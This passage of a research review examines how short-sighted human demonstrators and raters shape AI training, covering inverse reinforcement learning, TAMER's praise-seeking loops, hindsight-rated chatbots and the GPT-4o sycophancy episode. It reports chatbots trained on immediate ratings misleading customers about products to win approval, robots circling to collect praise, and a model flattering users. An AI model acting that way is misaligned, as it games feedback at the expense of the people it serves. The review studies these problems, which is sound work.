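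Nidadala and Guthi (*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) warn that shorter training segments can hide delayed consequences, just as records that end too early can. In one of their examples, a greedy action earns a reward of 1 at every step but leads to a large penalty after the segment ends. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to Park and colleagues' n-step returns, because the value estimate at the end of the n steps can still include the later penalty.

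But n-step returns can bring back the demonstrators' short horizon. In the earlier example of combining records, a learner that uses an estimate after one step values going from A to B at 2.71. With two-step returns, it values the same move at 0.95, because it uses what the people from A did next, which was to exit.

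## Inferring a short-sighted demonstrator's goals

Apart from behaviour cloning, every method so far starts with a reward that the developer has specified. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would make the recorded choices sensible, then plans for that reward from scratch. This looks like a way around a demonstrator's myopia. A system could learn from the person that the later prize is worth 3, then plan with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of the person's 0.7.

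Economists have long made the same kind of inference under the name dynamic discrete choice, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields. Inferring goals is useful because they carry over to situations where habits are no guide. For example, economists inferred Danish car owners' preferences and used them to predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. The rewards of a car journey arrive within the journey, so the drivers' discounting probably mattered little, but discounting matters much more when rewards are distant.

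### One choice, many explanations

Most methods assume that people choose noisily, as the demonstrators in the running example do. How often someone waits then reveals only the difference in value between the two options. The noisier demonstrator (τ = 0.2) waits 7.7% of the time, which implies a difference of −0.50. If "now" is worth 1, waiting is worth 0.50 to this person, so

R × γ_d⁵ = 0.50

where R is the later reward and γ_d is the demonstrator's discount factor. An observer who doesn't know γ_d has to assume a value for it.

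| Discount factor the observer assumes | Later reward inferred | Value of waiting, planning at 0.95 | The system's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Now |
| 0.85 | 1.14 | 0.88 | Now |
| 0.80 | 1.54 | 1.19 | Wait |
| 0.70 | 3.00 | 2.32 | Wait |
| 0.50 | 16.1 | 12.5 | Wait |

Every row fits the record equally well, and more records of the same choice won't show which is right. The natural default is the top row, where the observer assumes that the person discounts as the task does. That assumption is risky if experts discount as steeply as football executives do with draft picks. The myopia then becomes part of the inferred reward, where it is harder to remove than a habit in the reference policy. Weakening the anchor doesn't help, because the inferred reward also favours "now". Even a system that plans without discounting values waiting at only 0.65.

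The opposite mistake is also possible. If the person is patient and the prize is worth only 0.65 to them, a system that assumes a discount factor of 0.7 gives up a reward of 1 for something worth 0.50.

Knowing the discount factor isn't enough if the reward for "now" is also unknown. Suppose the observer correctly assumes 0.7. Subtracting 0.4 from the reward for "now" and 0.4/0.7⁵, or 2.38, from the later reward leaves 0.60 and 0.62. A person who discounts at 0.7 would wait exactly as often with these rewards as with 1 and 3. But a system that plans at 0.95 values waiting at 0.48 and takes the 0.60.

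To single out one reward, researchers have to add a restriction. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of fixing the reward of one reference action in each situation, as the table does by setting "now" to 1. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead favours simple rewards, such as those with few non-zero entries. But preferring simple rewards can favour impatience. In the example, the simplest reward that fits is 0.50 for "now" and 0 for waiting.

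### The gym membership

With hyperbolic discounting, the observer also has to decide which of the demonstrator's conflicting preferences to treat as the goal. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that has 30. Going home is worth 0. The person weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1+t), so the plan to join and exercise is worth

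−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

Once the person has paid the fee, exercise is immediate and its benefits are one step away. Exercising is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Going home is now the better option. Joining and exercising was worth 10.9 from the start when evaluated with γ = 0.95.

What the person does depends on how they deal with the conflict. Skalse and Abate define three types:

- A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so joins and exercises.
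- A naive person expects to follow the plan but reconsiders at each step, so joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never joins.

An observer who assumes steady discounting would misread two of these people. The naive person pays a fee and gets nothing for it, which a steady discounter would do only if they enjoyed paying or at least didn't mind it. The sophisticated person stays at home, and so seems not to care about fitness. A steady discounter with the same rewards and a discount factor below about 0.59 would also stay at home, so the observer can't tell foresight from simple impatience using the record alone.

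*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives a version with money. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but some of them would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Under the hyperbolic formula, anyone whose k is above 0.1 per day switches in this way.

### What the identifiability theorems rule out

A reward is identifiable if the behaviour determines it, up to differences that don't matter. Skalse and Abate prove that a demonstrator's behaviour generally leaves too many possible rewards to plan correctly with a different discount function. Their main negative result applies when the weight the demonstrator gives to a reward one step away differs from the planner's γ, and it covers nearly every environment in which choices affect what happens next. For any reward the demonstrator might have, another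 reward produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy at γ.

The proof uses the same kind of adjustment as the example with 0.60 and 0.62. Suppose a bonus of 1 is added for reaching some situation, and 1/0.7, or 1.43, is subtracted from the next reward. The two changes cancel for someone who discounts at 0.7, so their behaviour stays the same. For a planner that discounts at 0.95, the subtraction amounts to 1.36, leaving a net loss of 0.36. A large enough bonus, or a large enough penalty in its place, changes which action is best for that planner.

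This applies to steady discounters as well as hyperbolic ones. A second theorem shows that the problem still arises in some environments even when a hyperbolic demonstrator matches γ at the first step.

Skalse and Abate's assumptions mostly favour the observer, who knows the demonstrator's discount function and how actions lead to outcomes, and has unlimited data. Real observers know less, which makes the negative result stronger. The theorems also assume that behaviour comes from a single environment, every task ends within a fixed number of steps, and people choose with the usual form of noise.

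The theorems show that a misleading reward always fits the data, but not whether an algorithm will choose it or how much harm that would do on a typical task. They also allow rewards to take any value at any step. But an observer who already knows that "now" is worth 1 and that the demonstrator discounts at 0.7, and is unsure only about the size of the later prize, can work out that the prize is worth 3. Whether a developer can recover the true reward therefore depends partly on how much they know about it beforehand.

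### When a known bias helps

Chan and colleagues tested what happens when the observer does know a lot. They simulated people with various biases, including the short-sighted ones described earlier, and gave the observer a short list of possible rewards. They measured how much probability the observer assigned to the true reward after watching the person act.

An observer who knew the bias could learn more about the goals of some short-sighted people than about those of rational people. One test used a five-by-five grid with two prizes and holes to avoid. A far-sighted person took a detour around a hole to reach a prize worth 4, whether the smaller prize was worth 1 or nothing. A person who planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller prize when it was worth 1 but not when it was worth nothing, so only the short-sighted person's route showed whether the smaller prize was worth anything.

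The same thing happened in a driving simulator with four possible rewards. An observer's score is the average of −ln(probability given to the true reward), so lower is better and guessing scores ln 4, or 1.386. Observers scored 0.690 when drivers planned three steps ahead, 0.824 when they planned five, and 1.383 when they planned seven. The most far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever their goals, so watching them was hardly better than guessing.

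However, behaviour that reveals goals may be bad to copy. When the more short-sighted drivers cared a lot about speed, they revealed this priority by leaving the road to overtake. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act myopically when demonstrating, so that robots can infer more. That might work for a system that infers goals with the right model of the person, but a clone trained on the same demonstrations would learn to drive off the road.

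An observer with the wrong model of how a person plans can badly misjudge that person's goals. In one grid, a person who looked at most four steps ahead went to a nearby prize because the distant one was beyond that range. An observer who assumed noisy but far-sighted choice concluded that the nearby prize must be worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. Across the randomly generated tasks, an observer making this assumption would often have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess.

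The observer's model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was much better than assuming near-rationality. Even confusing a limited planning depth with a low discount factor did less harm than ignoring the myopia. This is encouraging, because a developer may be able to tell that demonstrators are short-sighted without knowing why. But in these tests, the list of possible rewards already excluded most of the alternatives in Skalse and Abate's theorems.

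Correcting for short-sightedness that a demonstrator doesn't have can also lead to wrong inferences about their goals. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student misjudged how long the work would take. An assistant that attributed the late nights to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys them.

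### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn the bias instead of assuming one. The basic obstacle, which they take from a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann, is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward if the person's way of planning can be anything. Someone who takes "now" might be trying to maximise a reward or minimise its opposite.

Two methods got around this problem. The first used demonstrators whose rewards were known to learn how they planned, then inferred the rewards of others who planned in the same way. The second required no known rewards. It started from a model of a perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the demonstrators, on the assumption that people are fairly good at what they do.

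The tests used randomly generated 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. The table shows the share of the best possible reward that a system earned by planning with the reward it had inferred. The methods in the first four columns model planning with a neural network. The method in the last column computes plans exactly and assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. "Noisy" demonstrators sometimes chose actions they valued less.

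| Demonstrator | Assumes optimal | Assumes noisy but unbiased | Learns bias, some rewards known | Learns bias, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
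| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |

Learning the demonstrator's bias helped much more when the demonstrations were noisy. With noisy hyperbolic discounters, learning the bias from some known rewards scored nearly twice as high as assuming the demonstrator was optimal. Without noise, the exact planner did best, even though it wrongly treated every demonstrator as optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well in these grids as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, because the system then only has to go there and stay. The exact planner's lowest noise-free score was with the myopic demonstrator, which settles for nearby rewards and may never head for the best square.

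Starting from a perfect planner was essential when no rewards were known. Without it, the average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6. Yet the version that scored 2.6 was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For myopic demonstrators, it predicted 62.8% of actions correctly, compared with 20.4% for the exact planner. These percentages are hard to interpret because several actions are often equally good, but the ranking suggests that a developer can't confirm that a system has inferred people's goals correctly by checking how well it predicts their actions.

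The need for known rewards also limits the better of the two learning methods. A developer would need tasks where people's true goals are known, and would have to assume that people are equally short-sighted in the task being studied. That assumption would fail for people who discount health and money at different rates.

### Small errors in the model of the person

No model of a person is exact, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a slightly wrong model can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. For tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, the proof constructs a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is far from the true one. The demonstrator departs from the model only in tiny regions around the recorded actions. A real person's bias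 is unlikely to be concentrated around the recorded actions in this way.

They also give a condition that prevents the problem. Roughly, as an outcome becomes more rewarding, a person who has begun to favour it must not turn away from it again. The formal version, called strong log-concavity, has a constant c that is larger when choices respond more sharply to rewards. When it holds, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most

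(2/c) × (KL divergence of the person's behaviour from the model)

For a wrong discount factor, this divergence is in turn at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ_m − γ_d| / [(1 − γ_m)(1 − γ_d)]

where γ_m is the discount factor that the observer assumes. The limit shrinks to zero as γ_m approaches γ_d, so a better estimate of the person's horizon gives a better guarantee. But it is very loose for large errors. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.7, it is 67. For comparison, always waiting had a divergence of only 2.56 from the noisier demonstrator.

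Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators on a grid who could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal of unknown value. As the demonstrators became more short-sighted, the error in the inferred value of the goal rose less than in proportion to the divergence between the assumed model and their actual behaviour. The researchers also collected data from ten people playing a moon-landing game. Inferences about where the players were trying to land were more accurate when the assumed model was closer to their actual behaviour. The players' main difficulty was allowing for gravity, so this part of the study didn't test myopia.

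Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify the reward, but Skalse and Abate show that this assumption can fail. The findings are compatible because they concern different amounts of prior knowledge. In the grid, the observer knew the waypoint was worth 1 and had only one unknown number to infer. A developer who must also infer the waypoint's value can't rely on errors staying small.

### Evidence that separates horizon from goals

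The simplest way to separate impatience from indifference to the prize is to change the delay. Two people might both wait 7.7% of the time when the prize is five steps away, even though one has a discount factor of 0.7 per step and values the prize at 3, while the other has a discount factor of 0.95 and values it at 0.65. If the prize is three steps away instead, the first waits 54% of the time and the second only 10%. If the immediate option is worth 1 and the observer knows how noisy the choices are, two delays are enough to work out both the prize's value and a constant discount factor. If the noise is also unknown, the observer needs a third delay, and further delays can test whether the discount factor is constant.

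Ordinary records seldom contain such variations, but they often include several people facing similar decisions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can reveal a shared reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions. These results assume that people discount exponentially and that the observer knows their discount factors.

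In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) remove the need to know the discount factors. They have in mind cases such as intensive care, where doctors may share a goal but differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. Each extra expert helps because their behaviour gives one equation for every action in every situation but adds only one unknown value per situation, plus an unknown discount factor.

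In a small test problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried had a reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour perfectly. About 40% of these rewards worked badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour. One of their methods, which can only approximate the answer, ranked the experts correctly by patience but didn't recover their exact discount factors.

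The method depends on the experts having the same goal. A doctor who takes patients off ventilators early may be impatient for visible progress, or may worry more about infection than other doctors do. If the observer assumes all doctors share one reward, it will treat a difference in values as a difference in horizon. Yao and colleagues leave the case where both vary to future work.

Commitment choices can reveal a conflict that isn't visible in ordinary behaviour. If the gym sold a membership that bound people to exercise, the sophisticated person in Skalse and Abate's example, who would otherwise stay at home, would buy it and pay up to 1 extra. Someone who doesn't care about fitness would refuse. Refusal is harder to interpret, because a steadily impatient person would also refuse, and a naive person would see no reason to pay extra to be bound to exercise they already expect to do. People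 may also refuse because they want to stay flexible, as Ericson and Laibson pointed out.

Stated plans help the observer infer the goals of the naive person, who says on joining that they will exercise and then doesn't. The mismatch rules out a settled dislike of exercise, but not a bad forecast, because the student with the late paper also had a sincere plan. Asking again just before the workout would help distinguish a bad forecast from a reversal of preference. A reversal is more likely if the person expects the same effort and benefits as before but no longer wants to go. Even then, the person has given two sincere answers, and the observer has to decide which one the system should serve.

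### Helping a hyperbolic discounter with a known goal

A system may not need to infer people's goals if they say what they want. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, consider an app that encourages someone to do physical therapy. The goal is known, so the app only has to predict when the person will settle for a nearby distraction and send a reminder that increases the weight they give the goal. Failing to send a reminder when the person needs one is worse than sending an unnecessary one.

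Planning with hyperbolic discounting is slow, so Moore and colleagues looked for a steady discount factor to stand in for it. They propose

γ_safe = 1/(1 + k)

A discount factor of 1/(1 + k) matches the hyperbolic curve at the first step, where the curve is steepest, and applies the same proportional drop at every later step. It therefore makes the person seem at least as impatient as they are. Under simplifying assumptions, including predictable results and no penalty for each step of effort, an app using this factor provably never misses a necessary intervention. A common alternative, exp(−k), is also safe in this sense but causes more unnecessary interventions. For k = 1, the two factors are 0.50 and 0.37.

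The stand-in also did well in simulations where the app had to learn how actions lead to results. Although the simulated people were hyperbolic discounters, apps that used γ_safe did better than those that modelled the hyperbolic curve. The hyperbolic models predicted people's values more accurately overall, but their remaining errors led them to miss more necessary interventions. When Moore and colleagues gave a hyperbolic model the true effects of actions, it performed as well as an app with perfect information. They didn't test real people or model preference reversals. The app also needs an estimate of k, which questionnaires can supply, though the usual ones ask about money.

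Moore and colleagues ask whether a well-chosen steady discount factor could work for inverse reinforcement learning too. In the now-or-wait example, using γ_safe, about 0.77, would cause errors in the other direction. A person with k = 0.3 values the prize of 3 at 1.2 after five steps, and usually waits. An app that uses γ_safe puts that value at 0.81 and sends a reminder the person doesn't need. An observer who doesn't know the prize and uses γ_safe to infer it from the same behaviour would estimate it at about 4.5. A system that plans for a prize of 4.5 would wait for it even when an immediate alternative was better.

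## Raters who judge before outcomes are known

Language models learn from raters as well as demonstrators, and raters usually judge an answer within minutes, before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Whether this gives the system a short horizon depends partly on what the scores mean.

### Rewards and verdicts

A score can be a reward, like the 1 and the 3 in the now-or-wait example, which a learner should add up over time. It can also be a verdict on a choice, which already takes later results into account. The numbers alone don't show which kind a rater meant, and a learner that mistakes one for the other can err in either direction.

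Suppose the rater gives rewards. Choosing "now" earns 1 immediately, while waiting earns 0 until step five, when it earns 3. A learner that treats each reward as a complete judgment of the action considers only the next reward, so it chooses "now".

If the rater gives verdicts and discounts at 0.95, as the task does, the first step of waiting scores 2.32, the second 2.44, and so on up to 2.85 as the prize gets closer. A learner that adds these scores, also discounting at 0.95, counts the same prize of 3 five times and values waiting at 11.6. It would wait for a prize of 0.3 when it could take 1 immediately.

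In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method from the University of Texas at Austin, a person watches the system act and scores its behaviour with praise or criticism. TAMER learns to predict these scores and always takes the action with the highest predicted next score, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. It allows for the time a person takes to press a key, but that is only a fraction of a second. The method relies on people being able to consider long-term effects when they judge recent behaviour.

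If raters can judge an action's later effects, TAMER loses nothing by ignoring later scores. A patient rater scores "wait" at 2.32 and "now" at 1, so TAMER waits. A rater with a discount factor of 0.7 scores "wait" at only 0.50, so TAMER chooses "now". TAMER therefore accounts for later outcomes only as far as its rater does, and some researchers want to use this limit as a safety method.

### Learners that circled for praise

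Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that having a system add up future scores can fail badly, even though it might let the system plan further ahead than its rater. The main reason is that people are generous with praise. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 people gave more positive reward than negative, including several whose systems were doing very poorly.

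Generous scoring is a problem when reaching the goal ends the task, because the praise ends too. Suppose a robot can walk in a loop that earns an average reward of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking in the loop forever is worth about 50, which may be more than any path to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.7, it is worth only about 1.7. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits.

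They first used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They built a model of human reward from each of 19 people's scores and trained a learner on each model. All 19 learners performed as badly as possible with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with 0.99. The learners that did worst generally collected the most predicted praise. However, the people had given their scores while training a TAMER system, which looks only at the next score, and may have adapted their scoring to it.

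In the next experiment, 42 people each trained a robot to get through a small maze whose shortest route took 19 steps. Each robot used a single discount factor throughout, either 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Most people who taught robots with the two highest discount factors gave more criticism than praise, so they did adapt, but often not enough. In 35 of the 42 cases, the scores contained at least one positive circuit.

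The problem largely disappeared when the robot returned to the start after reaching the goal, so it could keep earning praise. Robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 then did about equally well, but the most far-sighted, at 0.99, had also learned where the goal was. The others had mostly learned which steps people praised. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successful robots at 0.99 found another way to the goal, while none did at 0 or 0.7.

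This success depended on planning over the whole maze, which isn't possible in larger tasks. When the robot planned mainly over places it could soon reach, the median number of steps before it first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that the robot assigned higher value to places where it had already received praise than to unexplored ones, so it kept going back to them.

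### What a chat rating covers

Developers who train chat models on human ratings usually treat each reply as a complete task that ends when the reply is scored, even though the conversation may continue. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that this sets the discount factor between replies to 0. Some training methods also discount from token to token, but only within a reply, so raising that discount factor would not make the model consider what happens to the user next month.

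A discount factor of 0 would be hard to justify if ratings were rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that they are closer to verdicts. In their preferred model, people judge an action by how far it falls short of the best available one:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is again the value of action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of the best action in that situation. The best action scores 0 and every other action scores less. The chance that a person prefers one recorded stretch of behaviour to another depends on the difference between their total scores.

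One of their examples shows why this is plausible. In two clips, each two steps long, someone looking for a goal receives a reward of −1 per step. In the first clip they head straight for the goal, and in the second they end two steps further away than they began. The rewards in each clip total −2, but most people would prefer the first. An earlier paper, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), proposed this model and collected human preferences to test it. The model fitted those preferences better than one based only on the rewards within each clip.

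For a rater who discounts at 0.95, "wait" scores 0 and "now" scores −1.32. For one who discounts at 0.7, "now" scores 0 and "wait" scores −0.50. Knox and colleagues prove that if a learner has these scores exactly and uses them as rewards, the best policy is the same whatever discount factor the learner uses, so setting γ to 0.95 won't correct an impatient rater. In practice the learned scores contain errors, and they found that these errors can bring back loops that a far-sighted learner never leaves.

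The distinction between rewards and verdicts can also disappear. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Raters then see everything that follows each choice, so they don't have to forecast any of it.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

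Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared training on ratings given before an outcome is known with training on ratings given afterward. They built three settings in which a chatbot gives advice on shopping, restaurants or online courses. In each, a customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chooses one of three options or none. The chatbot can see the price and eight features of every option, though some features are listed as unspecified, and the customer has to ask it for this information.

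Their measure of true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, produced the training labels by acting as the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two stores and chose the one that had given better service. For each setting, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons and used them to train smaller models. In ordinary RLHF, the simulated customer judged the service right after the conversation. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer decided what to buy and learned how the purchase turned out before judging the service.

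Training on immediate judgements raised the shopping chatbot's ratings but made it less useful. For one model, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71, worse than if the customer had bought nothing. Training on judgements made with hindsight gave a lower rating, 0.41, but a utility of 0.18. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings, where hindsight feedback raised utility.

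Liang and colleagues then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. This choice determined the regret rate.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
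|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the chatbots differed by far less than chance variation between people would produce, so someone who collected only those ratings would have concluded that the chatbots were equally good. After the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a full point.

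The human study tested the finished chatbots, but the training labels came from a simulated customer. To check the simulation, Liang and colleagues gave ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each. The simulated customer agreed with the majority about the better store in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten shopping scenarios are a small sample and weak evidence about ratings of medical or career advice.

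### How hindsight works and where it stops

A chatbot can raise its immediate rating by making a product sound better than it is. This helps it much less under RLHS, because a separate world model predicts what happens after the decision without seeing the chatbot's claims. The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the much smaller model they were training, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

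They also calculate how much a limited view of the future can mislead a rater. If the rater sees N steps of results, the estimated difference in value between two courses of action is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (range of possible rewards) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 15.5 after four steps and 0.11 after 100. Hindsight therefore helps only if it reaches the result that matters. In the now-or-wait example, a rater who sees four steps of hindsight still misses the 3.

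A rater can also miss what would have happened after a different choice. In most of the experiments, the customer learned only about the item they bought, a condition that Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer got the right feature but paid too much, and would have had no reason to complain. Full information about every option would remove the incentive to mislead customers about the alternatives, but nobody has that information outside a simulation.

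Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when an outcome depends on many stages. A world model can easily look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but predicting where a career change leads in five years is much harder. Errors shared by all the simulated futures would carry over into the ratings.

### Misled raters and impatient raters

The people who rated the chatbots highly were misled about the product, not choosing a smaller benefit now over a larger one later. The whole session took about five minutes, and a perfectly patient person who believed the chatbot would have given the same first rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence about short evaluation windows and false beliefs, but it doesn't show that raters discount the future.

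Hindsight works well for a rater who did not know what would happen, but for one with a strong time preference, its effect depends on how the question is put. If the rater imagines standing at the start and is told that the 3 will arrive at step five, a discount factor of 0.7 still makes "now" look better. If the rater looks back from step five, the wait is already over. They may then compare only the prizes and favour waiting even for 1.1, which is worth only 0.85 by the task's standard, so hindsight can replace a bias towards early results with one towards late results.

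Several papers describe raters as myopic, but they base this on general psychology. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) suggests that people who label data often neglect long-term consequences, and cites research on hyperbolic discounting. It proposes giving a label less weight when a bias is likely to have affected it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists myopia among known human biases that could affect ratings.

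To test directly whether raters are impatient, researchers could have them compare answers whose results are stated and certain, varying only the delay. For example, raters could choose between a quick repair and a thorough one, with the savings from the thorough repair arriving next month in one version and in three years in another. If support for the thorough repair dropped by more than the task's discount factor justified, the raters would be impatient. No published study appears to have done this with people who rate language models.

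The effect may be weak among paid raters, because they receive neither the 1 nor the 3 and so have little to gain from the user's haste. Users who rate their own conversations have more to gain, because they feel the comfort or excitement of a pleasing answer themselves.

Raters may also have no settled view to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form an opinion only when asked for one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A label that favours "now" might have favoured "wait" if the question had been worded differently. More labels would average out this inconsistency if it were random, but the researchers found that it leaned in particular directions.

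### Immediate liking and later benefit

Several recent studies followed people for weeks or months, so we can compare what they liked at the time with how it affected them. The closest to a second rating is *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a small trial by Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026). Their browser extension prompted people to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight people provided 71 second ratings. Trust changed more than most other qualities, usually downwards. People explained that they had since checked the information, and mostly didn't attribute the change to the passage of time. The trial shows that the method can work, but eight participants are too few to show how common such changes are.

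Larger trials have studied warm or flattering chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to models that ranged from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. Participants talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale for engagement, the relationship-seeking models scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but 4 points higher by the twentieth. People nevertheless became more attached to the relationship-seeking models and sadder about losing access to them. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

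Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind used in training overestimate long-term approval. Their data support this for engagement, although ratings in week four still favoured the warmer models by a smaller margin. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between warm and cold models at any point, so a developer who asked about helpfulness would have had much less reason to make the model warmer.

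Flattery kept its appeal for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot or used no chatbot. In session after session, people felt better understood by the agreeable chatbot and found it more helpful, and the feeling of being understood grew over time. But by the end, its users were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They still spent as much time with other people as before.

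The damage is small, and the researchers had chosen topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep. Even so, the result shows that simply asking for ratings later can miss damage. After three weeks, people still liked the agreeable chatbot, and the damage appeared in how they felt about their friends. Offering a choice may not help either. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They were more likely to say it understood them, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful.

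Immediate reactions can also make something look worse than it turns out to be. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. People who discussed a problem reported lower well-being just afterwards, but the groups did not differ two to three weeks later. About three-quarters of those who received personal advice said they had followed it. A developer would have judged the advice too harshly by measuring well-being at the end of the conversation, and would have overestimated its value by counting how many people followed it.

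The longest follow-up is *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. They also didn't assign people to use a companion or go without, so people whose social lives were already getting worse may have been more likely to keep using one.

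These studies show that immediate approval is a poor measure of later benefit, but like the shopping experiment, they don't measure discounting. A user might knowingly accept a worse outcome later in return for comfort today, or might not foresee that outcome. Tutoring would allow a cleaner test. An exam some weeks later would measure benefit independently of how the student felt, and researchers could tell students beforehand which style of teaching leads to better marks. Students who still preferred the more pleasant lesson would be knowingly accepting lower marks for it.

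### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed how immediate approval can affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

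OpenAI gave two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

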